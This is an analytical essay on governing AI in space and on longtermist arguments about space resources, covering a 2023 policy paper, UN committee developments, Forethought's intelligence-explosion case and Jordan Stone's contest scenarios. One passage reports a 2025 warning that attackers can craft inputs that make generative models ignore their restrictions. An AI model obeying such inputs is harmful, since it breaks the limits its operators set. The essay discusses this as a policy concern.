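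Speed is another difficulty, even close to Earth. Brookings notes that AI systems in space can make decisions in microseconds, too fast for rules that assume a human decision-maker. It reads UNOOSA's advice as support for authorising AI decisions in advance within set limits, and compares this with the safety systems of nuclear power plants, which act without waiting for approval. The comparison fits collision avoidance, where moving out of the way is usually the cautious choice, but it fits weapons poorly because an automated weapon sets off something dangerous instead of shutting it down as a reactor's safety system does.

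Right after proposing its fixed limits, the 2023 paper concedes that human oversight is no "silver bullet" when lives are at stake, because people can do only so much to intervene in increasingly complex systems. This is candid, but it undermines the limits, which consist of human oversight. The paper's technical safeguards therefore matter more. For instance, a system could fall back on simple, cautious rules when a solar flare degrades its data, and a kill switch could shut it down after a serious security breach. But fully shutting down the system that supplies a station's air could kill the crew. For life support, it would be better to follow UNOOSA's recommendation that a system automatically revert to a safe mode or make a verified handover to a human operator.

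### A different question from Moorhouse's

Richards and colleagues treat AI almost entirely as a tool inside a satellite, a spacecraft or a command network. They mention artificial general intelligence once, when they set aside the question of whether anyone should develop it. Moorhouse's profile addresses the larger question of whether transformative AI will overtake early space policy altogether. The 2023 paper's reference list does not include the profile, although the Center had announced a year earlier that it would build on Moorhouse's profile. We can infer little from this about what Zilgalvis or Kaleagasi thought of Moorhouse's argument, because they had three Cambridge co-authors, including both corresponding authors.

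Because its subject is narrower, the paper avoids the main objection to the profile. Rules that prevent a false alarm in a nuclear command system protect people as soon as a state adopts them, and they don't have to last until anyone settles another planet. Like Moorhouse's case for arms control, the paper's case holds up even if superintelligence arrives soon. But it gives longtermists no particular reason to choose space over other work on military AI or nuclear risk.

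Leaving out general AI also weakens some of the paper's proposed remedies, such as a central registry of AI capabilities that are adequate for use in space. An inspector can describe and test what a collision-avoidance program does, but a general system that can plan, write code and operate equipment has too many abilities to list and test as easily. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega were already considering generative AI in military space operations in 2025, and they warned that attackers can craft inputs that make these models ignore their restrictions.

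### What has become of the proposals

Independent auditors would check the registry regularly. The authors also suggest creating an expert AI review board for the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) and expanding NASA's framework for civilian uses into an international standard that includes military ones.

For enforcement, they look first to national regulation of industry, then to treaties between allies, and eventually to coordination between rivals through bodies such as the UN or the World Trade Organization. The first step is realistic, since the Outer Space Treaty already requires states to supervise their companies. The military proposals are much harder to enforce, because each government would police itself. The authors don't say who would run the registry, what would happen to a state that refused to take part, or why China or Russia would accept a standard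 that began at an American agency.

Experts have since given COPUOS some of the advice envisaged in the 2023 paper. In April 2024 the International Institute of Space Law (IISL) set up an eight-member working group on AI, which completed a study that December. IISL presented the group's work to the committee's Legal Subcommittee in May 2025 and submitted a paper to the full committee in June. This was outside advice, though, not the work of a standing review board like the one proposed in 2023.

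In September 2025 UNOOSA suggested that states consider an international code of practice for AI in space. The code would require explainable systems, human oversight suited to the context, and guaranteed fail-safes for critical functions. It overlaps heavily with the 2023 paper, but nothing shows that UNOOSA drew on the paper, and NASA and the European Union had published similar principles earlier. UNOOSA's brief covers only civilian uses, so it omits the military limits that were the 2023 paper's main addition to NASA's framework.

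The committee would be a difficult place to house a new board. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2025) lists 17 agenda items for that year's session. None was specifically about AI, though delegates could have raised it under a broader heading such as "space exploration and innovation". Martinez (2026) reports in *COPUOS at a turning point* that the committee, which now has 110 member states and decides everything by consensus, failed to adopt a report at its next session in June 2026 and was left without an agreed agenda for 2027.

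Martinez also describes a shortage of money and staff at UNOOSA, which is struggling to keep the existing register of space objects up to date. The AI registry would compete for the same few people if UNOOSA ran it too. States might not cooperate either. Koskina (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and International Space Law*, notes that some may deliberately leave military space objects unregistered, and they would have at least as much reason to hide what their military AI can do.

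Arms control talks had not taken up the subject by mid-2025. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega found no binding rules that explicitly cover AI in space, and found that the UN forums on preventing an arms race in space had not explicitly addressed AI. They think changing the Outer Space Treaty would be politically and practically difficult, and suggest that an existing UN working group add AI to its topics. They also see an opportunity in a December 2024 General Assembly resolution on military AI, which two earlier resolutions that year had excluded.

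They also recommend regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a technology under relaxed rules while regulators watch. Britain funded one in 2024 for spacecraft that approach each other in orbit. Such a sandbox could supply the evidence that Ezell hoped to get by testing adaptive rules in space, and it doesn't require a treaty. Progress on shared rules for AI has been slower. In December 2025, *Space AI* still listed protocols on fail-safes and human oversight among the longer-term options.

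Koskina proposes a treaty that would leave the technology unregulated and instead list forbidden results, such as creating debris, launching uncontrolled autonomous attacks or suppressing signals. Existing space treaties apply to "space objects", by which their drafters meant physical things, and states that tried to fit AI into that category would have to rethink the basic concepts of space law. Under Koskina's treaty, states could keep their software secret, and other countries can track debris from the ground. But states would still have to agree on the list, and a breach becomes visible only once the damage is done. That could work for debris and jamming, but not for a false alarm in a nuclear command system, where the safeguards have to work before anyone launches.

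## Mars, AI policy and the debate on space governance from 2024 to 2026

Zilgalvis's only known talk on space governance is "The Path to Mars Governance". He gave it at Vision Weekend Europe 2024, an event run by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports ambitious technologies. The recording lasts nine minutes. Its web page, Foresight Institute's *The Path to Mars Governance @ Vision Weekend Europe 2024*, has no summary, and searches turn up no transcript or written version. It is unclear from the title what kind of law or government he had in mind.

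He and Kaleagasi also presented at a Foresight workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area that year. Foresight Institute's *2024 Space Futures & Governance* lists debris, incentives for a Mars mission and a sovereign wealth fund for the Moon among the possible topics. Foresight posted recordings of several sessions, but none by either founder of the Center.

### From RAND to venture capital

Several short biographies, most of them undated, trace Zilgalvis's move into AI policy, and he may since have left any of the jobs they describe. Foresight Institute's *Gustavs Zilgavis*, a podcast listing from about October 2024, describes him as a technology and security policy fellow at RAND, an American policy research organisation, where he specialised in the geopolitical and economic implications of AI. He was also studying for his master's at Stanford, where the Freeman Spogli Institute listed him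 in the class of 2025 with a focus on cyber policy and security.

The biography in Foresight Institute's *2025 fellow gustavs zilgalvis* doesn't mention RAND. It adds a scholarship at Stanford's Gordian Knot Center for National Security Innovation and an associate position at Lux Capital, a venture capital firm, and lists policy and strategy consulting for Google DeepMind as past work. It probably dates from before the summer of 2025, because it still describes him as a master's candidate.

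By November 2025, the staff directory The Org listed Lux among his former employers and showed him as a fellow at Fifty Years, another venture capital firm, and again as a consultant at Google DeepMind. The directory also gives 2024 as the end of his directorship of the Center, while the Foresight biography still lists him as a founding director. People often keep that title after they leave, so both may be right. It is unclear where he works in late 2026.

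Zilgalvis remained interested in space. His RAND biography lists only AI as his specialism, but his later Foresight biography lists both AI and "the space domain". Searches found no publications by him since 2024.

In *Space governance is not a cause area*, Jordan Stone reports the impression that many effective altruists who once worked on space had also moved into AI safety or work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). Stone attributes part of this decline in space work to the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had funded the Space Futures Initiative. Zilgalvis's reasons for his own move are not on record.

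### How AI could bring the race closer

While Zilgalvis worked on AI, the longtermist case for space governance came to depend on it. In the 2022 Forum exchange, participants had mainly cited AI as a reason against early work on space, but in August 2025 Forethought cited it as the main reason the work was urgent.

Forethought's argument begins with an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so each advance speeds up the next. Technology and industry would then speed up as well, and settling space could become easy soon after superintelligence arrives. A country or company that seized resources in the solar system could turn a temporary technological lead into a permanent material one and outgrow all its rivals without a war. Almost all the other resources anyone will ever use lie beyond the solar system, so deciding who owns them could shape most of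 the future.

The amount of energy at stake is enormous. Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and Forethought speaks of a billionfold gain. A billionfold increase takes 30 doublings (2^30 ≈ 1.07 billion), so the wait depends almost entirely on the growth rate:

- at 3 per cent a year, roughly the growth of today's world economy: about 700 years
- doubling every year: 30 years
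- doubling every six months: 15 years

At today's growth rate, nobody alive today needs a policy on this. In the two faster cases, people already working in space law would see the outcome within their careers. The argument therefore depends on the forecast about AI. Forethought suspects that space lawyers and governments ignore the subject because they think very rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years is extremely unlikely. It expects decision-makers to take notice only deep into the intelligence explosion, perhaps a few years before settlement begins. By then the working rule may well be "seizers keepers", under which whoever grabs a resource first holds it indefinitely.

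### Rules that expire, and rules that wait

Forethought would prefer to delay large-scale mining and settlement until people are wiser about how to use space. States could ban certain uses outright, require the approval of many countries before anyone claims a resource, or agree only on looser norms. The United States matters most because its decisions set precedents. It is currently very permissive towards private mining.

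Governments could also agree now on rules that take effect later. Forethought suggests "if... then" agreements triggered by the start of an intelligence explosion, or by the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Governments might sign these more readily because they would give up nothing today. But someone has to decide when the condition is met, and the signatories would have the strongest reason to dispute it at that moment. The 1 per cent test is at least measurable, provided they agree in advance whether satellite television and navigation count as part of the space economy.

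Other rules could have an end date. Forethought's model is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members started under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Forethought adds that once machines can think fast, a law might expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years.

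Expiry dates address Moorhouse's worry about locking in bad rules too early. But if "seizers keepers" applies once a ban on claiming asteroids expires, a country that expects to be ahead by then has a strong incentive to block renewal. The default rule if negotiators fail to agree then matters more than the length of the ban.

Forethought's most modest proposal is a clause in any new space law that makes travel beyond the solar system, or claims to resources there, conditional on international agreement. It thinks an advocate could get this adopted without much resistance. That is plausible because hardly anyone has enough at stake yet to oppose the clause, but it also means few people would defend it later.

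Forethought itself thinks the world will probably not choose to delay. Somebody would then have to decide how to divide space, and Forethought admits it has no good answers. It asks whether every person should get an equal share, whether future generations and digital minds count, how many star systems to leave as nature reserves, and whether owners should be allowed to create beings that suffer terribly.

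### Stone's three contests

Stone sees three opportunities for a single actor to take control of the long-term future. The first is on Earth, using the most powerful AI or machines that copy themselves. If nobody succeeds, the next contest is over a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. If several powers end up sharing the Sun, they compete for the rest of the galaxy. Stone guesses that the contest on Earth determines about 70 per cent of the long-term future, the one around the Sun about 30 per cent, and the one for the galaxy almost nothing.

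The last figure is so low because a swarm is the best launch pad. Stone imagines one actor who sends a laser-driven craft straight to Alpha Centauri and another who stays behind to build a swarm. The builder can interfere with the lasers, so the craft arrives late or can't slow down and flies past the star. The builder then sends faster probes.

Stone illustrates the contest around the Sun with an asteroid-mining company that uses its own metal and silicon to make solar collectors, which then power more mining to supply more collectors. In Stone's model, the first array grows about 80-fold in four years. If the company began with $500 million of equipment, a rival who noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. Rivals could also shade each other's collectors by building closer to the Sun, until the equipment would overheat, which might leave the best engineer in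 sole control.

Stone argues that every step already has a legal precedent. American law lets companies own what they mine, the Hayabusa2 and OSIRIS-REx missions brought back asteroid samples with little complaint, and NASA's Parker Solar Probe orbits the Sun on solar power. These are weak precedents for taking most of the Sun's output. The Outer Space Treaty has no specific rule on sunlight, but its ban on national appropriation covers all of outer space, not only celestial bodies, so a swarm that shut everyone else out could well breach it.

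The timing is the least well-supported part. Stone expects construction to start between 2035 and 2060 and to take 20 to 60 years. When a commenter asked where those numbers came from, Stone called them a subjective opinion, based partly on an unpublished reworking of a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg about taking Mercury apart. The commenter thought construction could go much faster. Growing a one-million-tonne colony to the mass of Mercury takes about 46 doublings, so machines that doubled every month would finish in four years, if they could get rid of the heat.

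Stone also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company could hide its purpose for a while, because the collectors would be thin and hard to see edge-on. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that most of the technology doesn't exist, the few groups working on parts of it are short of money, and developing the rest quickly would take a research effort larger than Apollo, which nobody could keep secret.

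### Whether the contest ends on Earth

The strongest challenge to Stone's 30 per cent came from two readers who accept that growth could be explosive. One argued that anybody able to build self-copying factories in space could also build them on Earth, so all the leading powers would already be racing to expand and none would casually give a rival a year's start.

A short calculation shows what a year would be worth. If two rivals both double their industry every T years and one starts L years earlier, the leader stays ahead by a factor of 2^(L/T). With a one-year lead:

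- doubling every year: 2 times as large
- doubling every three months: 16 times
- doubling every month: about 4,000 times

The faster the growth, the more decisive a small lead becomes, but this is just as true on Earth as in orbit.

The other reader, whom Stone addresses as Tom, suspected that growth on Earth alone could settle the matter. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts, and Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, so energy use could double about 13 times before matching that amount, although waste heat would cause trouble well before then. If growth also speeds up as an economy gets larger, the biggest power pulls steadily further ahead. Tom wrote that in that case it is unclear that the contest around the Sun adds much.

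Stone replied that a weaker country might overtake the leader by putting a huge share of its resources into space while others competed on Earth. Stone added that an early mover might shut its rivals out of space, and that growth on Earth must eventually slow, but conceded that the contest around the Sun might matter very little. This argument holds only if the leader on Earth lets the weaker country launch. Rockets launch from a few visible sites, and a government with a large lead in AI and weapons could probably stop them. Space therefore decides the outcome mainly when rival powers are too evenly matched to stop each other, which is also when they would find agreed rules useful.

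Stone thinks preventing a monopoly would not be enough, and is about 90 per cent confident that unchecked competition for the galaxy would be a moral catastrophe. If one star system in a million did something terrible, such as creating huge numbers of suffering digital minds, about a thousand out of a billion independent systems would do it. Stone has therefore asked whether a self-sustaining colony on Mars might be the point of no return, after which expansion continues by itself. But a body strong enough to police every star could also become a tyranny, which Stone counts among the best objections to creating one.

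### A cause or a speciality

Earlier, in February 2025, Stone had doubted that space governance was a separate cause and compared it with international policy, a skill that people can apply to many problems. Somebody who understands space law can help prevent wars between great powers, monitor the climate or reduce s-risks. On this view it makes little sense to rank space governance against pandemics, and its specialists should spend more time building networks and helping colleagues in other fields.

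David T, the commenter who had disputed 80,000 Hours' ranking of space governance, went further and called the field mostly a background consideration. He thought CleanSeaNet, which uses satellites to catch ships dumping oil, probably does a lot of good for the money, but he would class it as environmental law enforcement. He added that SpaceX's American licence requires it to bring down its old Starlink satellites, and that if the company ever ignored this duty, a lack of research would not be the reason.

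Stone replied by listing problems specific to space. The United States and its rivals China and Russia want bases near the Moon's south pole and disagree about how to claim a site. Mining could change asteroids' orbits, and no policy covers that risk. Operators can burn up old satellites in Earth's atmosphere, but the Moon has no atmosphere, so lunar orbits could fill with debris. David T agreed that these concerns were valid but doubted that more research would get governments to cooperate.

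These examples show that the field has work of its own, but not that it belongs among the world's top problems. Only something like the contest for the Sun could show that, and that argument depends on forecasts David T had no reason to accept.

### Whether the lock-in argument proves too much

A different critic on the Forum accepted the forecasts but rejected the conclusion. The critic argued that if AGI is close and matches people at everything, it will also be able to work out good space policy. Early rules would then matter only if AGI locks in whatever rules it finds in place. But it would presumably lock in everything else too, including dictatorships, racism, class differences and the market position of every large company. Since nobody can fix all of that in ten years, the critic concluded that people who believe in lock-in should worry about AGI itself.

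Forethought partly answers this in its essay. It considers lock-in much more likely for space than for the rights of digital minds, which it also wants people to settle carefully. Space also has a mechanism for lock-in that racism and class lack, since the first to arrive can take physical possession of something nobody owns yet and use it to keep others out. And Forethought doesn't ask anyone to perfect the world in time, because a temporary ban on claims would keep the question open and be much easier than answering it.

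This justifies a small amount of space work, mainly on clauses and delays. The critic's main point still holds, because a ban would do little if one company or government controlled superintelligence and could ignore it. Forethought seems to share this priority, since it discusses ways to prevent dictatorship after AGI before discussing space.

### Orbital data centres and a new organisation

AI companies may need space law sooner than any of these scenarios suggest. Google's Project Suncatcher is exploring solar-powered computing in orbit, and Elon Musk has discussed thousands of AI satellites. Suncatcher's researchers hope for launch prices of about $200 per kilogram, roughly one-fifteenth to one-twentieth of the price on SpaceX's Falcon 9. The critic of lock-in was sceptical, calculating that even at that price, launching an ordinary solar panel would cost about $4,000, or 10 to 30 times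 its retail price.

That comparison is too harsh. Panels for space can do without heavy glass, they can stay in sunlight almost all the time, and a data centre uses the power where it is. A fairer test asks whether the electricity saved on the ground pays for the launch. Suppose, for illustration, that a satellite weighs 10 kilograms for each kilowatt it supplies, lasts five years, and saves $500 of electricity per kilowatt each year:

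break-even launch price = ($500 × 5) ÷ 10 kg = $250 per kilogram

On these invented numbers, $200 would be cheap enough, and the roughly $1,500 Moorhouse gave for the Falcon Heavy would be six times too much. The work of building, cooling and repairing the satellites would lower the threshold, while long waits for permits and grid connections on Earth would raise it. If launch prices fall below the threshold, companies will have a commercial reason to put large solar arrays in space, and regulators could apply the practices they develop in licensing those arrays to anything bigger.

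Stone and Chase Hamilton are spinning a new organisation out of Forethought, after a six-month research sprint there on space governance. They plan to study orbital data centres, military activity beyond Earth orbit and the use of AI to process space surveillance data. Forethought's readers are mostly effective altruists and people in AI, whereas the new group wants to work with space lawyers, companies and governments. Its aims resemble those of the Center for Space Governance in 2022, but nothing connects Zilgalvis to the new group.
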